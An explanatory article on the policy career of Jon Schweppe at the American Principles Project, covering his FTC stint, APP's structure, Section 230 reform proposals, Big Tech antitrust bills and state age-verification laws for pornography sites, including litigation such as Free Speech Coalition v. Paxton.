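# Jon Schweppe's policy work at the American Principles Project

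## Schweppe's career and the American Principles Project

Jon Schweppe is an American social-conservative policy advocate, best known for his work on Big Tech, as critics call the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. He was policy director of the American Principles Project (APP), a socially conservative advocacy group in Arlington, Virginia, until March 2025. He then spent most of a year at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He is now a senior advisor at APP.

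Schweppe's career matters to technology policy because it is part of a dispute among Republicans over how far government should regulate business. The party long favoured light regulation. APP belongs to a faction that wants government to use liability law, antitrust and age limits against technology companies, which it says harm families and silence conservatives. Schweppe lobbied lawmakers for these measures from outside government, went to work for the head of an agency that can act on some of them, and then returned to APP.

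### From an Illinois campaign to APP

Schweppe studied economics and finance at Augustana College and then worked on several political campaigns, mostly on communications and policy, according to his American Principles Project staff biography. The biography doesn't name the campaigns, but one was Bobby Schilling's in 2014, where Schweppe was communications director. Schilling, a Republican, was trying to win back his seat in Illinois's 17th congressional district from the Democrat Cheri Bustos, who had beaten him in 2012 by 53 percent to 47, according to WVIK's *Schilling Announces* (2014).

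The press releases in River Cities' Reader's *Jon Schweppe* give a fair idea of the job. In one, Schweppe attacked Bustos for backing the 2013 Ryan-Murray budget, which he described as a $6 billion cut to veterans' benefits. In another, he told the Rock Island County clerk to fix the county's electronic voting machines after the campaign received more than 20 reports from voters who believed the machines had switched their votes. Bustos kept the seat. The releases were ordinary rapid-response work and did not concern technology companies.

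The campaign also connects Schweppe to APP's current president, Terry Schilling. He is Bobby Schilling's son and managed his father's winning campaign in 2010, according to American Principles Project's *Terry Schilling*. Schweppe may have come to the group through this connection, though neither man's official biography confirms it.

Schweppe started at APP in December 2014, a month after the midterm elections, according to ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe*, a copy of the financial disclosure he filed on entering government. On it he reported a single title, policy director, from December 2014 to March 2025. He may have held others, since people often list only their latest title on such forms. Resistance Library Podcast's *Jon Schweppe* lists him as "Director of Policy and Gov't Affairs", so the job had at least one other name. There is no firm record of a sequence of promotions.

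Alongside his work at APP, Schweppe was managing partner of a consultancy, 924 Strategies LLC, from June 2021 to February 2025. His disclosure lists consulting income from sources including Americans for Carbon Dividends, which campaigned for a carbon tax with the proceeds paid to households, and DCI Group, a Washington public-affairs firm. Neither is an obvious match for a family-values organisation, and the form describes the work only as "Services as Consultant".

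He also held a Lincoln Fellowship from the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank in California. The fellowship is for people already working in politics and the media, and Terry Schilling is also an alumnus. Schweppe has written for the *New York Post*, *Newsweek*, *First Things* and *The Federalist*, among others, and publishes a newsletter called Populist Solutions. An earlier newsletter, Disrupt, dates from 2021, and according to Reletter's *Disrupt by Jon Schweppe*, it ran to at least 75 issues.

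Schweppe is known in technology policy for his work since about 2020. That year he co-authored an APP report on amending Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what users post and for good-faith decisions to remove it. He then worked on campaigns for age checks on pornography sites. *The Washingtonian* magazine included him in its list of the "Most Influential People Shaping Policy" in 2022 and 2023, and APP's biography attributes both listings to his work on Big Tech.

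### Eleven months at the FTC, more or less

On 9 March 2025 Schweppe announced on social media that he was joining the FTC as senior policy advisor to Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump had made chairman that January. MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025) reported the hire three days later, along with that of Myles Lynch, a former assistant solicitor general in the Florida attorney general's office.

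MLex, a news service on regulation, called Schweppe APP's "former" policy director, but according to his disclosure, he undertook to take unpaid leave from APP for as long as he held the federal job. Such leave is lawful, and the form exists so that officials declare it. But it meant that Schweppe had a standing tie to an advocacy group with strong views on what the FTC should do, and that his return was foreseeable from the start.

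Schweppe returned to APP in February 2026. Weingarten (2026), in *People — ‘Project 2025’ contributor steps away from FTC*, reported on 10 February that he had left the agency for his old employer after serving there "for much of 2025". In *Fund the FTC*, a newsletter post from spring 2026, Schweppe likewise wrote that he had served at the agency "last year" before rejoining APP in February. Neither source gives the day he left the agency, which could have been at the end of December or some weeks later, so he spent between nine and eleven months there.

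He did not get his old title back. By March 2026 APP's policy director was Paul Dupont, and Schweppe's present post is senior advisor.

An advisor in the chairman's office has no vote. The commissioners decide which cases to bring and which inquiries to open, and the agency's career lawyers do most of the work on them. So the FTC's actions in those months, including its work on AI and children, cannot simply be attributed to Schweppe. He has said little in public about his part in them. *Fund the FTC* is mainly a tribute to Ferguson, whom Schweppe calls "a brilliant lawyer and litigator", and an appeal for a bigger budget.

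### The Project 2025 credit

The headline on Weingarten's report describes Schweppe as a "Project 2025" contributor. Project 2025 was the Heritage Foundation's effort to prepare for the next Republican presidency, with a book of policy proposals and a pool of vetted recruits. The name became widely known during the 2024 election, when Democrats used it as an attack.

Jon Schweppe is listed as a contributor to Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, with the American Principles Project as his affiliation. He is not one of the named authors who wrote its 30 chapters. The contributors are a much larger group who volunteered time to help them. The list does not match contributors to chapters, so it is no evidence that Schweppe worked on the FTC chapter, which the law professor Adam Candeub wrote. According to a note above the names, the contributors and their organisations do not all agree with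 the recommendations.

The Heritage Foundation's *2025 Presidential Transition Project Forms Advisory Board With Leading Conservative Partners* (2022) lists APP among the 21 organisations, besides Heritage itself, on the project's first advisory board. A second person from APP, Adam Korzeniewski, is among the book's contributors. This places Schweppe and his employer in the coalition that prepared for a second Trump administration, but it does not show which proposals he shaped, if any.

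### What APP is

Robert George, a professor of jurisprudence at Princeton, and Frank Cannon, a political strategist, founded APP in 2009. Its first political director was Jeff Bell, a veteran of Ronald Reagan's 1976 campaign. These details come from InfluenceWatch's profile *American Principles Project*, much of which relies on APP's own web pages. The conservative Capital Research Center runs InfluenceWatch.

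The American Principles Project consists of three legal entities. The main one is a 501(c)(4), the tax category for "social welfare" organisations. Such a group can lobby without limit and do some election work as long as politics is not its main activity, and it generally does not have to disclose its donors to the public. The other two are a foundation and a super PAC, a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. The super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

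In practice the same people staff all three. Schweppe listed each as a source of pay for his work as policy director. Anthony LaBruna is the group's executive director, according to the American Principles Project's *Anthony LaBruna*, and the FEC's *ADR 1195* lists him as treasurer of the PAC. The case was a minor enforcement matter from the 2024 election cycle, under the rules on reporting receipts and spending. The commissioners approved a negotiated settlement 4–0 and closed the file in April 2025.

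APP is a small organisation whose income varies widely from year to year. Its advocacy arm took in $783,435 in 2019, just over $6 million in 2020, $2.7 million in 2021 and $5.1 million in 2022, according to tax filings tabulated by InfluenceWatch. The two highest totals came in national election years. Contributions made up close to 99 percent of the 2022 income, but most of the donors are not publicly known. The board's chairman is Sean Fieler, an investment manager who has sat on the boards of several other conservative institutions. LittleSis, a user-edited database, lists the hedge-fund billionaire Robert Mercer as a donor, but this is weak evidence and doesn't show how much the group depends on him.

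The American Principles Project wants to make the family, in its own phrase, "the most powerful special interest group in Washington, D.C." Its "Big Family" initiative, which Terry Schilling launched in June 2021, was deliberately named to echo Big Pharma and Big Oil. The reasoning is that industries get their way in Washington because they organise, spend money on elections and punish politicians who cross them, while parents as a group do none of this.

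APP also claims to be the only pro-family group that takes a direct part in elections, but that depends on a narrow definition. The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion organisation for which Cannon has also worked as a strategist, has spent heavily on elections for years. Still, APP differs in emphasis from older groups such as the Family Research Council, which mainly does research and lobbying.

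"Big Family" also helps explain how a social-conservative group came to work on economic regulation. If the family is an interest group, it can have opponents in business as well as in government. Terry Schilling drew that conclusion in an American Principles Project statement about the FTC. He listed tricks on consumers, inflated housing costs and companies that "prey on children online" as harms to families, and argued that "protecting families must come before protecting corporate interests".

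### Campaigns outside technology

For most of its history, APP has believed that Republicans lose when they avoid social issues. In a review published after Mitt Romney's defeat in 2012, the Republican National Committee advised the party to play down these issues. An APP affiliate responded with its own report, pointing out that Republicans had just run almost entirely on the economy and lost. For the 2016 primaries, the group graded the candidates on several issues and asked them to promise to sign the First Amendment Defense Act, a bill to protect people from federal penalties for acting on a traditional belief about marriage. Most agreed, including Donald Trump.

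APP was an early opponent of Common Core, a set of national standards for school English and mathematics, and lobbied Indiana to become the first state to repeal it. InfluenceWatch says this lobbying succeeded, citing APP's own account of its history. In 2021 the group pushed for tighter state election laws, including identification rules for postal votes in Georgia and Texas.

APP drew the most notice for opposing transgender athletes in girls' and women's sports. It was among the first conservative groups to take this up, and by 2019 the national press was covering its attempt to make the subject an election issue. Through the super PAC, Terry Schilling has directed campaigns meant to make women's sports and parental rights in education "key Republican issues". As that wording suggests, the advertising is aimed partly at the party itself, so an ad that fails to elect anybody can still succeed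 if other Republican candidates copy it.

The American Principles Project's advertising spending is hard to determine. Its advocacy arm spent $5.8 million in total in 2020 and $4.6 million in 2022, including salaries and lobbying, so it cannot have spent more than that on advertising in either year. The super PAC's spending is in addition to these amounts.

The evidence that this work had an effect is weaker still. After the 2024 election, Schweppe appeared on the Anchoring Truths podcast episode *The Ads that Shaped the 2024 Election with Jon Schweppe* to discuss the commercials that had contrasted a candidate "for they/them" with one who was "for you". The host billed them as the most influential of the race, but the best-known was the Trump campaign's ad against Kamala Harris, not APP's. Crediting APP would require evidence that the message moved voters, who were also concerned about inflation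 and immigration, and that the Trump campaign got the idea from APP. Trump's victory establishes neither, though the second is at least plausible, since APP had been urging Republicans to run on this subject for five years.

### What a policy director does

APP's president is broadly responsible for strategy, messaging and political activity. The policy director, according to American Principles Project's *Jon Schweppe* (2018), "advances the organization's legislative priorities" by working with legislators in Congress and the states and with like-minded organisations. At a group of this size, that usually means choosing which bills to back, drafting proposals for legislators' staff to turn into bills, recruiting other organisations to sign on, and arguing for the result in meetings and in the press. The policy director cannot enact legislation, and nearly every success is also credited to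 a legislator and several allied groups.

A letter that APP sent on 13 March 2026 is a good example of the work, though Dupont had the job by then. It asked the chairs of the House and Senate appropriations committees to give the FTC $575 million for the 2027 fiscal year. Trump had requested $427 million, and a House subcommittee settled on $384 million, the same as the year before. Schilling and Dupont signed for APP, along with people from seven other centre-right organisations. Conservatives seldom ask for larger agencies, so the letter relied on the financial argument that one settlement with Amazon had brought in $2.5 billion, several times the FTC's annual budget. Of that, $1.5 billion was refunds to customers, and the $1 billion that went to the Treasury was still more than double the agency's budget. The letter credits the settlement to Ferguson's leadership, although the FTC had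 sued Amazon in 2023 under his Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan.

Schweppe did not sign the letter. He reprinted it in his newsletter the following month, about two months after leaving the agency it was meant to help, and told readers that $384 million was "too low".

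## Section 230 and antitrust as tools against large technology companies

In 2020 Schweppe proposed a change to Section 230 that would make the largest technology companies easier to sue. A year later he urged Republicans to vote for antitrust bills, mainly because he thought Section 230 reform had no chance while Democrats held Congress and the White House. He didn't abandon the earlier idea, and APP has campaigned on both since.

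### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court held an internet service liable for a defamatory post on its message board, according to Perry's *Big Tech's Big Moment Finally Arrives at Supreme Court* (2022). The court treated the service as a publisher because it had been removing some posts. A competitor that removed nothing would have been safer, so the ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

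Section 230's main protection covers hosting, and it bars treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. As Perry explains, courts generally ask whether the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service (nearly every website and app qualifies), whether the claim rests on someone else's information, and whether the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. If the answer to all three is yes, the claim fails.

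A separate provision protects a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable, whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". This wording gives companies broad discretion and does not require political neutrality. Many courts also apply the protection for hosting content to removals, reasoning that deciding what to take down is part of a publisher's job.

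Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, contains its own exceptions. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions, including those for obscenity and child sexual abuse material. It does not affect intellectual-property or communications-privacy law, and since 2018 it has allowed some sex-trafficking claims. State law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230, so most state-law suits over users' posts fail. Section 230 also does not protect a company from liability for material it helps to create or develop.

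### The 2020 report

In *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids* (2020), Schweppe and Craig Parshall, a civil liberties lawyer, proposed keeping Section 230 but attaching conditions to it. They argued that in 1996 Congress gave companies an immunity that no other industry has, and in return expected them to keep indecent material away from children and to provide a forum for "a true diversity of political discourse", a phrase from the statute's opening findings. The following year, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the accompanying restrictions on indecent material, but the immunity remained.

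The report treats Section 230 immunity as part of a bargain with technology companies. Some conservatives thought Facebook removed too much content, while some parents thought it removed too little. According to the report, both groups were objecting to the companies' failure to keep their side of the bargain, and the remedy for both was to make the immunity conditional.

The history supports only the claim that Congress wanted services to screen out indecent material. Congress also expressly protected their decisions to remove lawful speech, which is hard to reconcile with an expectation that they would follow the First Amendment. The line about political discourse describes what the internet offers and doesn't set any conditions.

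The report's child-safety conditions apply to services of all sizes. A service would lose its protection from civil suits if it materially contributed to illegal conduct, or if it facilitated or knowingly permitted an adult's illicit digital contact with a child. It would also lose protection if it facilitated or knowingly permitted the distribution of material that is indecent, obscene or harmful to children by failing to run an effective system for screening out under-18s. APP later pursued the same idea through state age-verification laws.

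The speech condition applies only to "market-dominant Big Tech platforms", which would keep their immunity only if they moderated in a way "reasonably consistent" with the First Amendment rules that bind the government. Users whose lawful posts they suppressed would gain a right to sue for damages. The platforms could seek certification from the Justice Department and the FTC, where Schweppe later worked. A court could consider the agencies' findings but would not have to follow them.

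Parshall and Schweppe name Facebook, Google, Amazon, Apple and Twitter as examples but set no threshold for dominance, such as a number of users or market share. Their evidence of bias is a list of incidents, including a Catholic college's ad that a platform blocked because it showed a crucifix and the fact-check labels on President Trump's posts. They don't compare these incidents with the treatment of liberal users, so the list can show that platforms made bad decisions but not that those decisions affected conservatives more often.

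The report reached legislators. The American Principles Project announced in 2020 that a new bill in Congress "closely aligns" with the blueprint, and used the same words about a bill in 2021. Neither bill became law.

### A worked example

Suppose a large platform removes a lawful political post and leaves up an obscene video that a child can open.

Under current law, a user whose post is removed has almost no grounds to sue. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and a platform's terms of service nearly always let it remove posts at its discretion. If she does find a claim, perhaps for breach of contract, the company can invoke Section 230's removal shield and probably its hosting shield.

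The child's parents have a more natural claim, for negligence. But a user uploaded the video, and the parents are in effect suing the company for publishing it, so Section 230's protection for hosting bars the claim. Federal prosecutors could still charge the company under obscenity law if they could prove it knew about the material, but the parents can't bring that case themselves.

Under the 2020 proposal, the user who wrote the post has a good case. Because the platform is dominant and the government could not lawfully have removed her post, the platform loses its immunity and she can use the new right to sue. If she had posted on a small platform, the proposal would not change her position.

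The platform loses its immunity from the parents' suit if it had no effective age screen and knowingly permitted the video, but keeps it if the child got around an effective screen. Even if the platform loses its immunity, the parents must still prove negligence or some other wrong, because the proposal gives only censored users a new right to sue.

The two conditions are compatible here because obscenity, in its narrow legal sense, has no First Amendment protection, and the platform may delete it for everyone. Ordinary pornography is a harder case because the government can't ban it for adults. A dominant platform that prohibits nudity, as Facebook does, might therefore face lawsuits for deleting it and might have to host it behind an age check. That would be an odd result for APP to bring about. Parshall and Schweppe might answer that a ban on all nudity doesn't discriminate between viewpoints,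 but they don't discuss the problem.

### Moderation as protected speech

The speech condition faced a larger difficulty four years later. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms moderate political content, and two industry groups, NetChoice and CCIA, sued. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and ranks posts for a feed like Facebook's. The First Amendment protects those choices, and a state may not override them to get the political balance it prefers.

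Parshall and Schweppe had argued that platforms are "just conduits" for other people's speech and so have a weaker First Amendment defence than newspapers. After *Moody*, this is difficult to maintain for curated feeds. The Court left open how the First Amendment applies to other services, such as direct messages, and to feeds that respond only to a user's own behaviour. The Florida case continues. Masnick reported in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) that Judge Robert Hinkle declined to rule for either side without a trial, but again reasoned that moderation has First Amendment protection.

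Their other constitutional argument is stronger. They wrote that Congress would only be attaching conditions to a benefit it had handed out with "no strings attached", not forbidding anything. Courts often allow such conditions, though they are wary of those that require giving up a constitutional right. The argument also doesn't cover the new right to sue, because letting a user collect damages for a deleted post penalises the deletion, whether or not the platform keeps its immunity.

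Justice Clarence Thomas has made a related complaint, which a June 2026 California Assembly paper quotes. He wrote that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections", but disclaim that responsibility when it could lead to liability. I think Section 230's defenders need to answer this point, since it is awkward for a platform to call a recommendation its own speech in one case and somebody else's in another.

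 It supports making platforms answer for what they promote, however, and lends nothing to a duty to carry posts they would rather remove.

Another objection is that liability would cause platforms to delete more content. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits Section 230 with letting services host users' speech without being liable for all of it. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group on the left, expects platforms to moderate aggressively wherever they see legal risk, and to remove minority users' posts first. Some conservatives also expect more deletion. Levey (2023), who heads the conservative Committee for Justice, warned that those hoping for a narrower immunity "are likely to be disappointed by a post-230 world".

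The 2020 proposal partly addresses the objection, because a dominant platform could face lawsuits for deleting too much as well as too little. The objection still applies to smaller services, which would face new liability only for what they leave up and have less money for lawyers. These services include the alternatives that conservatives turned to when they were unhappy with Facebook and Twitter.

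### *Gonzalez v. Google*

In February 2023 the Supreme Court heard its first case on the scope of Section 230. Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, was killed in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, alleging that YouTube's algorithms had recommended the group's videos. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the algorithms "neutral tools" and found that Section 230 protected them.

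Parshall and Schweppe wrote about the case the following week in *Google v. Section 230*, an article in The American Conservative. They rejected the idea of neutral tools and quoted Justice Neil Gorsuch: "I'm not even sure any algorithm really is neutral." They doubted that the Court would settle the matter and wanted Congress to act instead.

Parshall and Schweppe relied most on an exchange between Justice Samuel Alito and Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt. Alito asked whether Google would collapse if it were liable for defamatory posts. Blatt replied that other websites might, "because they're not as big as Google". They took this to show that Congress could impose stricter liability on the largest companies and spare everyone else. This is a fair point about survival, but it doesn't address the worry about over-removal, because a company that can afford to pay damages may still prefer to delete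 the post.

On 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court disposed of *Gonzalez v. Google* in a three-page unsigned opinion that avoided Section 230, according to Inside Class Actions' *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court unanimously held that hosting terrorist content did not amount to aiding and abetting an attack. The Gonzalez family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*, so most of their complaint failed too, and the Court sent it back to the Ninth Circuit. Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* points out that lower-court rulings protecting recommendations stayed in place.

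### The turn to antitrust

Schweppe made his case for antitrust in *Time to Trust Bust Big Tech*, an article published in The American Conservative in November 2021 with support from the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation. He wrote that Section 230 reform would need a Republican House, Senate and president, and so could not happen before 2025. Concentrated corporate power was a less partisan subject, and the House Judiciary Committee had already approved six antitrust bills that June with some Republican votes.

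Schweppe argues that censorship by a private company matters because the company is dominant, and that nobody would worry much if there were "20 Facebooks owned by 20 different companies". A user banned by one could go to another. This fits the 2020 report, in which companies have a duty to follow the First Amendment because they are dominant. That duty would end if antitrust enforcement succeeded in ending their dominance.

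The bills would not lead to 20 Facebooks as directly as the argument suggests. The most drastic, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would separate conflicting lines of business, such as Amazon's marketplace and the products Amazon sells on it, but would not split one social network into several. The ACCESS Act comes closest, because it would let users take their data to a competitor and require services to work together. Even then, competing networks might adopt similar rules to please the same advertisers.

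Schweppe discussed seven bills in the article, and APP backed two more in 2022. Their fates were very different.

| Bill | Main effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act | Gives states more control over where their antitrust cases are heard | Law, December 2022 |
| Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act | Raises fees for mergers of $1 billion or more and lowers them for smaller ones | Law, December 2022 |
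| Foreign Merger Subsidy Disclosure Act | Makes merging companies disclose foreign-government subsidies | Law, December 2022 |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Stops dominant platforms from favouring their own products | Not passed; reintroduced June 2026 |
| Open App Markets Act | Loosens Apple's and Google's control of app stores | Not passed; reintroduced June 2025 |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Restricts dominant platforms' purchases of potential competitors | Not passed |
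| ACCESS Act | Requires data portability and interoperability | Not passed |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Bars platforms from owning conflicting lines of business | Not passed |
| Journalism Competition and Preservation Act | Lets news publishers bargain jointly with platforms for payment | Not passed |

APP endorsed the six House bills before the committee voted, and Schweppe co-signed letters to Republicans in September 2021 and on app stores in January 2022. By June 2022 he insisted that "the votes are there" in the Senate but conceded that the companies had done well at "running out the clock", according to American Principles Project's *APP Calls for Senate Vote on Antitrust Bills* (2022). The Senate never held the votes he wanted.

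Congress put three modest antitrust measures into a spending law in December 2022 but left out the bills that would have restricted the platforms' conduct. In the American Principles Project's *Congress Passes Big Tech Antitrust Bills in Omnibus Package* (2022), Schweppe called the result "a much needed boost to antitrust enforcers" and added that much more remained to be done. NetChoice was also pleased, because lawmakers had dropped the "key components of a years-long antitrust crusade". It had more reason to be pleased than Schweppe did, because the law helps governments bring and pay for cases but doesn't change what a dominant platform may do.

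### Populists against free-marketeers

Much of the resistance came from Schweppe's own side. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the House Judiciary Committee, lobbied his colleagues against even the three-bill package, while Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, championed the broader set. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative Ken Buck defies GOP leadership in charge against Big Tech* reports that Jordan and the House Republican leader, Kevin McCarthy, argued that the bills did nothing about censorship.

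Free-market conservatives had a deeper objection. The Heritage Foundation's *Five Conservative Principles to Apply Against Weaponized Antitrust* defends the consumer welfare standard, a test of whether conduct harms consumers, for instance by raising prices. On this view, a law that punishes companies for their size or politics gives the government a power that the left will use later. The think tank R Street made a more practical case against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act when senators revived it in 2026. Its *Reintroduced American Innovation and Choice Online Act would harm consumers* argues that the bill would prohibit the product integrations that make search engines and phones convenient.

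Populists reply that private power can threaten liberty as much as public power does. As an FTC commissioner, Meador called concentrated economic power "just as dangerous as concentrated political power" in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*. Schweppe made a more tactical argument, comparing funding antitrust enforcement to funding the police, which conservatives already support, and telling Republicans that their voters would not accept inaction. He cited a Pew survey in which 80 percent of conservatives said that social media companies have too much power and influence in the economy. The survey is good evidence of discontent, but not of support for any particular bill.

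The alliances vary by issue. Heritage opposed the antitrust bills, but in *A Measure That Would Force Big Tech To Protect Kids Online* it favours ending Section 230 on a fixed date to force Congress to negotiate a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* is more consistently free-market, opposing every attempt at repeal and treating moderation as the platforms' own speech.

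### Section 230 in late 2026

Congress has not adopted the 2020 proposal, and the main bills now before Congress would repeal Section 230 outright. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act with eight colleagues in December 2025. It would repeal the law two years after the bill's enactment. A House bill from Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, would repeal it on 31 December 2026.

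The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, lists APP among the Senate bill's promoters. If the list is right, APP's position has shifted somewhat since the 2020 report, in which Parshall and Schweppe wrote that Section 230 "still has value". Schweppe was at the FTC when the bill appeared, so the endorsement can't simply be credited to him. Repeal would achieve only part of what he had proposed. The parents in the example above could sue, but the person whose post was deleted would still have no right to have it restored and no new claim for damages.

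The courts have moved faster than Congress, mostly by distinguishing a platform's design from its users' posts. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claim that Instagram's features addict children (Mealey's, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the law's real value lay in ending weak cases before the legal bills mount. Also in August, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a similar addiction case from Nevada (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

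Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses. Five of the Senate bill's ten sponsors are Democrats, so a repeal bill focused on child safety could well return. The speech condition has much worse prospects. Schweppe wrote in 2021 that Democrats would oppose any such measure, and since *Moody* they have also had a constitutional argument against it.

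## Age verification for online pornography

APP has had far more success with age verification than with Section 230 or antitrust. Age verification laws require a website or app to check that users are old enough before giving them access. Louisiana became the first state to impose this requirement on pornography sites in 2022. About half the states now do so, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025. There is good evidence that these laws change which sites people look for, but very little evidence on whether they achieve their purpose of reducing the number of children who see pornography.

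### APP's case and Schweppe's part in it

Schweppe and Parshall set out APP's position in full in *How States Can Protect Kids from Online Pornography* (2023). They believe that pornography within easy reach of minors is illegal obscenity, and that the Supreme Court wrongly decided the two cases that protected it online, *Reno v. ACLU* in 1997 and *Ashcroft v. ACLU* in 2004. But they were writing for state legislators, who had to work within those rulings. In both cases the Court accepted that government has a compelling interest in keeping pornography from children, but objected that Congress had burdened adults more than necessary.

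Schweppe and Parshall chose age checks partly for tactical reasons. In 2021 Utah had passed a law requiring phones and tablets to come with a content filter switched on, but it takes effect only if five other states pass similar laws, and technology companies had already helped defeat such bills elsewhere. The pornography industry, they wrote, "has few advocates willing to defend its interests". They wanted to deal with the distributors first and the companies that merely provide access later.

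Supporters also point to psychological harm. Researchers can't ethically show pornography to children in an experiment, so most of the evidence is correlational. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that link adolescents' exposure to depressive symptoms, lower self-esteem and greater acceptance of sexual aggression. The paper cautions that adolescents who already have these problems may be more likely to seek out pornography.

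Schweppe's 2020 report proposed withdrawing Section 230 immunity from services without an effective age screen. In 2023 APP worked with a Texas legislator on HB 3357, a bill to let people sue anyone who broke the state's existing law against distributing harmful material to minors. That November, Schweppe and Parshall published a model age-verification law. A year later APP filed a brief in the Supreme Court case over Texas's law, and on 15 January 2025 it led a rally outside the Court. Schweppe was still policy director then, but he was at the FTC by the time the Court ruled. After returning to APP, he spoke about age verification at the State of the Net conference in February 2026 and wrote an article on it for his newsletter in March.

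Louisiana's age verification law came before APP's model law, which is a marked-up copy of Utah's, so APP did not start the movement. In *SCOTUS in Support of Age Verification for Online Pornography*, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that published its own proposals for states in 2022, lists APP as one of several partners.

### How Texas HB 1181 works

Texas enacted HB 1181 in June 2023. The law applies to commercial sites where more than a third of the content is "sexual material harmful to minors", as the law firm Sidley explains in *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. The definition adapts the legal test for obscenity to minors. The material must appeal to a prurient interest, be patently offensive for minors and lack serious value for them. This covers most commercial pornography but not a museum's collection of nudes.

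An adult in Houston who opens a covered site must show that she is at least 18 before she sees any of the material. She can use a digital ID, or the site can verify her age using government-issued identification or "transactional data", such as mortgage, education or employment records. The site may do this itself or hire a contractor, and neither may keep her identifying information afterwards.

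The state attorney general enforces the law and can ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties. A site that fails to check ages faces up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gets in as a result. Keeping a visitor's identifying information can cost another $10,000 each time. Search engines, internet providers and news organisations are exempt.

A social network can carry an enormous amount of pornography and still fall below the one-third threshold, because most of its posts are about something else. It is also unclear how to measure a third of a website. Schweppe and Parshall asked whether a court should count videos, words or lines of code.

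Schweppe and Parshall's model law would count each webpage separately and end the exemption for search engines, which would have to check a user's age before displaying pornographic images but not before running a search. It would also let families sue, with punitive damages for reckless conduct. The change is drastic for social networks, since a platform would meet the threshold if harmful material made up more than a third of a single user's page. Section 230 would still protect the platform in most cases. Schweppe and Parshall tried to avoid this by treating a platform that recommends illegal content as a co-creator of that content, but a state can't narrow a federal protection by writing its own definition.

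### From Louisiana to half the states

Louisiana's age verification law, Act 440, took effect in January 2023. The state legislature soon found the enforcement too weak and passed a second law, which let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day, and up to $10,000 more per violation from companies that knowingly failed to check ages. Utah, Mississippi, Arkansas, Virginia, Montana, Texas and North Carolina had passed similar laws by November 2023.

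The number of states requiring age verification reached 19 in November 2024, according to the American Principles Project's *APP Files Brief in SCOTUS Case Backing Texas Age-Verification Law* (2024). It was 23 by the following June. Missouri's requirement took effect on 30 November 2025 and brought the total to half the states, 404 Media reported. Schweppe (2026) also gave the figure as 25 that March in *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year*. A later APP fact sheet, *Don't Fall for Big Tech's Latest Fake Talking Point About "Digital ID"*, puts it at 26 and links to a list kept by the adult industry's Free Speech Coalition.

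Many sites did not obey the age-verification laws. In August 2023, a reporter at the *Virginia Mercury* tried to open 65 leading pornography sites from Virginia, which had just begun to require age checks. One site checked ages, ten blocked visitors from the state, and 54 did nothing. Schweppe and Parshall cited this test under the heading "The Current Age Verification Laws Aren't Effective Enough".

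Pornhub, one of the largest sites, accepted Louisiana's digital ID but withdrew from Utah, Virginia, Arkansas and Mississippi, then from Texas in 2024 and Florida at the start of 2025. Adults in those states lost access even if they were willing to prove their age. The company chose to withdraw in protest, though legislators in later states could foresee this.

### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

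The Free Speech Coalition sued Texas before HB 1181 took effect, and Judge David Ezra blocked the law in August 2023. He accepted its purpose but found that Texas had "more effective and less restrictive" options, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, later upheld the age checks but struck down a separate requirement that sites display health warnings about pornography, because it compelled speech.

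Both sides agreed that Texas may keep pornography from children, but they disagreed about how strictly courts should review a law that also burdens adults, who have a constitutional right to see most such material. Ezra had used strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that no less restrictive method would work as well. Filters on children's devices are the obvious alternative, which is largely why the federal law failed in 2004. The Fifth Circuit had used rational-basis review, under which nearly any sensible law survives.

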